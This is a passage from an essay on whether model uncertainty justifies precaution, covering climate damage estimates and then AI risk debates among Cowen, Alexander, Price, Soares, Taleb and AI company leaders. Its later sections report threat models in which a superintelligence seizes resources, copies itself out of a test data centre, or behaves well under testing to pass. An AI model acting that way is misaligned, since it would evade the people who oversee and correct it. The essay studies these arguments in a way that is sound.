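Weitzman then used the answers in two ways. He first assumed a single typical rate of decline for the tail, which gives a 0.25 per cent chance that sensitivity is above 10°C if it is above 4.5°C. When he instead treated the rate as unknown and averaged over the possibilities, the chance rose to 1.7 per cent, nearly seven times as high. For 6°C, the two methods give similar chances, 19 and 23 per cent. They differ more at higher sensitivities because the scientists who expect a rapid decline assign almost no probability there, so the average depends mostly on those who expect a slow one.

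This supports the claim that doubt about a model fattens the tail, and it relies on ordinary probability theory without assuming infinite losses. The numbers deserve little trust, however. Weitzman called the exercise extremely crude, and he had to assume that a rate of decline estimated from two points holds for the rest of the tail. The survey also predates the 2021 assessment.

Temperature is also only half of the problem, since warming matters because of the damage it causes. Berger and Marinacci compare three damage curves that other researchers fitted to the same 20 estimates, most of them for warming of 3°C or less. The table gives the average loss as a percentage of world output.

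| Warming | Quadratic curve | Exponential curve | Sixth-power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3°C | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 4°C | 4.5 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| 5°C | 7.1 | 14.1 | 30.5 |

The curves nearly agree at levels of warming for which there are data, but differ more than fourfold at 5°C, where there are almost none. Norman and colleagues were right that large changes would take us beyond the statistical record. But even the largest estimated loss, nearly a third of world output, is a catastrophe that people could in principle recover from.

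### Removing a stressor or adding a remedy

Norman and colleagues recommend reducing carbon dioxide emissions but do not say how fast, by how much or at what price. The 2014 paper gives a little more guidance. In it, Taleb and colleagues prefer to remove the cause of a threat, an approach they call *via negativa*, and warn that new interventions have side effects that may be as bad as the original danger. They compare overreaction to dangerous surgery for a benign growth.

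Curry reads this as an argument against both geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate, and new restrictions on energy. She suspects that the economic hardship from emission cuts could be worse than the warming, and would rather help vulnerable regions adapt, which has immediate benefits and doesn't require a forecast.

Her reading is plainly correct about geoengineering. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, for example, would add a second large disturbance to the one caused by emissions, and if the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within years. But the same passage supports emission cuts, because it recommends reducing the activity that generates the threat, which for climate change is mainly burning fossil fuels. Read himself wants people to stop producing emissions "as swiftly as feasible" and to stop widespread deforestation,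 and he opposes geoengineering for the same reasons he opposes genetically modified crops.

Curry still has a point, because a measure that reduces human interference with the atmosphere can be a huge intervention in the economy. Modern farming runs on diesel and on fertiliser made with natural gas, so an overnight ban on fossil fuels could well cause the starvation that Briggs predicts. Read calls the harm from lost economic growth comparatively "lesser / trivial", which is much too quick if the loss falls on people who are already poor. His advice to look for a safer third course also doesn't show how rapid cuts would avoid an economic collapse.

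Economies are fragile too, so the principle that harm grows faster than the dose also applies to emissions cuts. A given cut spread over thirty years should do far less damage than the same cut made in one year. The principle also applies to the choice of replacements for fossil fuels. Taleb and colleagues advise spreading humanity's effects on the planet over many unrelated kinds of pollution, so that misjudging one of them can't do disproportionate harm. A mixture of energy sources is therefore safer than a single replacement used on a global scale, even if that replacement is nuclear power. This reasoning favours steady cuts and varied substitutes, but it doesn't determine how large the cuts should be.

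### What model uncertainty does to the target

Economists have tried to calculate one. Berger and Marinacci combined the three damage curves with 11 estimates of how much warming each tonne of carbon causes, which gave 33 models. They looked for the total emissions since pre-industrial times that would leave the world best off after subtracting climate damage and the cost of cuts. The answer depends on how a policymaker handles uncertainty about which model is right. The last column of the table converts each total into warming, using the average of 1.6°C per trillion tonnes of carbon.

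| How the policymaker treats the 33 models | Best total, trillion tonnes of carbon | Approximate warming |
|---|---|---|
| Averages them all equally | 1.85 | 3.0°C |
| Averages them, with extra dislike of not knowing which is right | 1.81 | 2.9°C |
| Tries two sets of weights and uses the more pessimistic result | 1.77 | 2.8°C |
| Considers only the worst model | 1.54 | 2.5°C |

Uncertainty about the models favours lower emissions, but not by much. A strong dislike of that uncertainty lowers total emissions by 2 per cent, and complete pessimism lowers them by 17 per cent. Any total above 2.26 trillion tonnes is too high in all 33 models, so a policymaker could adopt that limit without deciding which model to believe. This agreement also counts against Curry's view that only the prospect of ruin could justify global cuts, although the cuts in question are modest. Emitting less than 1.54 trillion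 tonnes costs more than it saves in all 33 models.

None of the models includes ruin, so even the most pessimistic policymaker is guarding against a severe loss of income. The results would be different if one of them did. Berger and Marinacci also assume that the true model is among the 33, which Norman and colleagues doubt. Berger and Marinacci themselves describe their application as perhaps too simple for setting policy. Robert Pindyck (2015) goes further in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, calling models that combine climate science and economics "close to useless" for policy analysis and arguing that assigning probabilities to relationships nobody understands adds nothing. Berger and Marinacci's calculation is better evidence about the direction and rough size of the effect than about the right target.

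Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, explain that a dislike of model uncertainty favours deeper emissions cuts only if the cuts narrow the gap between the models' outcomes. Suppose that in one model warming is dangerous and cuts prevent much of the damage, while in another warming is mild and cuts achieve little. Cuts then help most in the worse world, narrowing the gap. But if the worse world is one where clean energy is ruinously expensive, cuts would make that world poorer still, and the same dislike of uncertainty would favour smaller cuts. Heal and Millner add that, in simulations with a standard economic model, the attitude to uncertainty made a large difference only when damage rose steeply at high temperatures.

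### Acting early or waiting to learn

These calculations assume that people decide only once. But people can wait and learn more, and greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive when the money spent can't be recovered. Suppose a programme of emissions cuts costs 100 and will prevent damage worth either 180 or 40, with equal odds. Acting now brings an average gain of 10. Waiting until scientists know which figure is right brings a gain of 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 40. If the two figures are further apart, say 220 and 0, acting now still brings an average of 10, but waiting brings 60.

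That leaves out the damage that builds up during the delay. Waiting is better only if this damage averages less than 30 in the first case and less than 50 in the second. The damage is mostly permanent, because the warming from each tonne of carbon dioxide lasts for centuries.

The value of waiting for an answer also depends on how soon it arrives. Scientists took more than thirty years to narrow the range for climate sensitivity. We may learn some facts too late to use them, because crossing a tipping point is the surest way to locate it. Taleb and colleagues make the same point about ruin in general.

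Some emissions cuts require less sacrifice than others. Scrapping a new power station wastes most of what it cost, while replacing an old one with a cleaner one when it wears out wastes much less. A government can also lower a carbon tax if warming turns out to be less harmful than expected. Saltelli and colleagues, quoted by another correspondent in *Issues in Science and Technology*, warned that overconfidence in forecasts could lead to policies that "reduce, rather than expand, available options". That is a good reason to start with cuts that are easy to reverse, but also a reason not to delay all cuts, because carbon dioxide is much harder to remove from the air than to emit.

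## Applying the argument to artificial intelligence

Neither the letter nor the 2014 paper discusses artificial intelligence, but other people have argued about whether uncertainty over AI is a reason for caution. Much of that argument goes back to a 2023 essay by Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, which *The Free Press* reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen points out that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era foresaw what would follow. He expects AI to be just as disruptive and recommends "radical agnosticism", meaning that every specific scenario, including human extinction, should be treated as unlikely. He distrusts long arguments for doom because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a changed world might still function.

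The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, wouldn't make the danger 1 per cent, because the hundred aren't equally likely. A lack of proof wouldn't make the danger zero either. He writes that early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors dismissed human-to-human spread because nobody had yet studied it.

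Alexander is right about the inference but leaves out much of Cowen's case. Cowen expects a great deal of disruption and raises the obvious objection himself, that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is impossible because the stability Americans are used to is ending anyway. He argues that AI would at least bring benefits, including help with other threats to human survival and a longer American lead over China. He also supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it. Comparing alternatives in this way is reasonable, but the comparison favours going ahead only if extinction is unlikely, and Cowen's case that it is unlikely relies on nobody being able to foresee it.

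Alexander makes a mistake of his own when he writes that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 per cent. AI might wipe out humanity, leave people about as well off as now, or make them much better off. Under that rule, someone totally uncertain about all three would have to give each 50 per cent, for an impossible total of 150 per cent. His own estimate of a 33 per cent chance of extinction comes, he says, from thinking about the question at length, rather than from this rule.

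Alexander's conclusion is also weaker than the letter's. He denies that uncertainty makes AI safe, whereas Norman and colleagues hold that uncertainty adds to the danger. Someone could accept everything Alexander says about the fallacy and still not think that greater uncertainty is a reason to worry more.

### How small a risk people can ignore

The philosopher Huw Price makes an argument closer to the letter's in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price says he takes no side on how large the danger is, but he objects that the editors dismissed it without being nearly certain enough to do so.

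He uses aviation to set a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. A person who is 99.9 per cent sure that AI won't destroy humanity accepts 10,000 times that risk.

Model uncertainty makes such a low limit very hard to meet. Suppose an expert calculates that the risk is 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation rests on a mistake and the risk is actually 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Price makes a similar point without numbers when he asks whether those who dismiss the danger have considered that they might be wrong.

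But a risk too large to ignore may still be worth taking. Patients accept operations far more dangerous than a flight when the illness is worse. Price's rule is therefore a stronger objection to the *Nature* editorial than to Cowen, who takes alignment seriously enough to pay for it and thinks the alternatives are worse.

### When doubt about AI raises or lowers the danger

In the ruin calculation, a wider spread of possible outcomes raises the chance of ruin only if the expected outcome is safe and the added doubt doesn't move that outcome further from the threshold for ruin. People disagree about whether AI meets even the first condition, so the same doubt can raise some people's estimates of the chance of ruin and lower others'.

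An optimist might put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 1 per cent, and a pessimist at 95 per cent. Suppose both then admit a one in five chance that their whole understanding of AI is wrong, in which case they would put the danger at 30 per cent. The optimist's estimate rises to about 7 per cent, and the pessimist's falls to 82 per cent. Uncertainty therefore gives the optimist more reason for precaution, as the letter argues, but it makes the pessimist less worried, although 82 per cent is still an overwhelming reason to stop.

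The result depends on the 30 per cent that each would fall back on without their own model. On climate, someone who discards the detailed forecasts still has the physics of greenhouse gases and the geological record. There is no agreed fallback for AI, and Alexander shows how easily people can choose one to suit themselves. He counts about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.

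Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds the pessimist's view. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, he called building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, "a death sentence" if anyone does it soon with anything like current methods. He complained that people mishear him as warning of a tiny risk that deserves attention because the stakes are so high. He argues that developers can't control what goals these systems acquire in training. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, so he expects that a superintelligence would take the resources people need to live.

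Soares does not claim to know how this would happen. He compares it to a six-year-old playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where anyone can predict the winner but nobody can predict the final position. Leonard Smith made the same kind of argument about climate with his speeding train, but his rests on well-tested physics, while Soares relies on a theory about how minds unlike any yet built would behave. Doubt about that theory is a reason to lower his estimate, but it helps the case for carrying on with AI development only if the estimate falls very far.

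Soares does argue from uncertainty about timing. He can imagine superintelligence arriving in less than two years or in twelve, and says that anyone confident it is far off would need to understand intelligence much better than people do now. This is close to the letter's reasoning, since someone who expects plenty of time to prepare has more to lose by being wrong than to gain by being right.

### What Taleb and Read think of AI

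Taleb has declined to apply his own principle to AI. He told Walker that he had trouble discussing AI in terms of precaution, because he saw no way for it to multiply and take over when a robot couldn't climb stairs and people can switch a computer off. Walker asked about an AI that could automate AI research and so improve itself. Taleb replied that people should wait to see whether it could, and impose constraints then. He thinks nobody can constrain research in advance. He opposes releasing modified crops into nature, but not studying them.

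This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper, which puts the burden of proof on those who propose the dangerous action. It is also hard to reconcile with Taleb's statement earlier in the same interview that people who know nothing about a process should assume it can produce extremes unless they have a solid reason to rule them out. His best defence is that precaution requires a credible route to worldwide harm, and he didn't see one.

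That defence has weakened. Legged robots could already climb stairs, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* the AI company Anthropic reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. That is at least the start of what Taleb said to wait for. His distinction between research and release also holds less well for AI than for crops. If Soares is right that a superintelligence could copy itself out of the data centre where its makers were testing it, the experiment itself would expose the world to the danger.

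Read reaches nearly the opposite position in *What is to be done?*, the abstract of a talk. He thinks it very doubtful that anyone will create a genuine superintelligence, and denies that existing systems deserve to be called intelligent. Yet he calls AI "immensely dangerous" and thinks a world that leaves it largely unregulated is insane. He expects it to worsen other dangers, including disinformation, accidental nuclear war, financial collapse and engineered diseases.

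Read's view fits the 2014 paper better than Taleb's does, because that paper traces fat tails to connected systems in which one failure sets off another. Read's view also doesn't depend on any prediction about superintelligence. But the dangers he lists differ greatly in how far they could spread and whether people could recover from them, so the ruin test would have to be applied to each one separately.

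### How AI differs from carbon dioxide

Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in parts per million, and more of it means more warming. AI has no comparable quantity. Computing power is easy to count, but developers keep getting more from the same amount. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model predicts each word about as well as an even guess among eight words, so lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one such measure. Anthropic instead tracks how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

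Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show whether each step adds danger, or how much. A more capable AI could do more damage, but it could also protect people from other AIs. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Pachocki calls the need for such defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he adds that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Carbon dioxide is different, since nobody seriously proposes emitting more of it to protect the climate from other people's emissions.

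Harm from AI could spread more like harm from modified crops than like harm from carbon dioxide, because software can copy itself and one system that starts small could in principle do worldwide damage. Taleb's exemption for small nuclear reactors, whose accidents stay local, wouldn't cover a program that could run anywhere.

Precaution may also cost less for AI than for climate, at least at first. Cutting emissions takes away fuels that the whole economy runs on, but no economy yet depends on superintelligence. Soares would let people keep using existing chatbots but would stop the training of new models by monitoring the specialised chips and huge data centres that training requires. He thinks this monitoring will get harder as chips improve.

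Delaying advanced AI would delay its benefits, including any protection against other catastrophes. Suppose those other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, and safe advanced AI would remove them. A ten-year delay then adds about 1 percentage point of risk. If the danger from AI is put at 33 per cent, the delay improves the odds of survival as long as it brings that figure below 32. But if the danger is put at 0.5 per cent, a delay that long would lower the odds even if it made AI completely safe. More uncertainty doesn't settle whether to wait, because the yearly danger and the amount of protection AI would give are just as uncertain as the danger from AI.

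### Who has to prove what

In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) puts the burden of proof on those who fear extinction, and thinks they are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. Price puts it on those who would set the fear aside, because wrongly ignoring a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. He compares this with criminal trials, where the burden falls on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious harm. Soares puts it on the companies racing ahead with AI.

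In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published the proposal closest to the 2014 rule, a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its signatories want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. They don't specify what evidence should produce that consensus, and it may be hard to find. Soares compares testing an AI to choosing a dictator by putting the candidate in charge of a small village for a week. A bad candidate who wanted the job would behave as well as a good one. If a dangerous system can pass the same tests as a safe one, developers can't meet the burden of proof by testing behaviour alone.

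OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed something milder in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The 2014 rule would stop development until someone had shown it to be safe, whereas their proposal lets it continue until it reaches a limit and applies the burden of proof only there. Its effect therefore depends heavily on who sets the limit and who judges the safeguards.

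It also depends on measuring capability correctly. In his article that November, Pachocki had suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. They would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring what AI systems do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures for loss and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach a model to do things such as solve scientific problems and write code. A model could therefore become more capable at that stage without coming closer to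 the limit.
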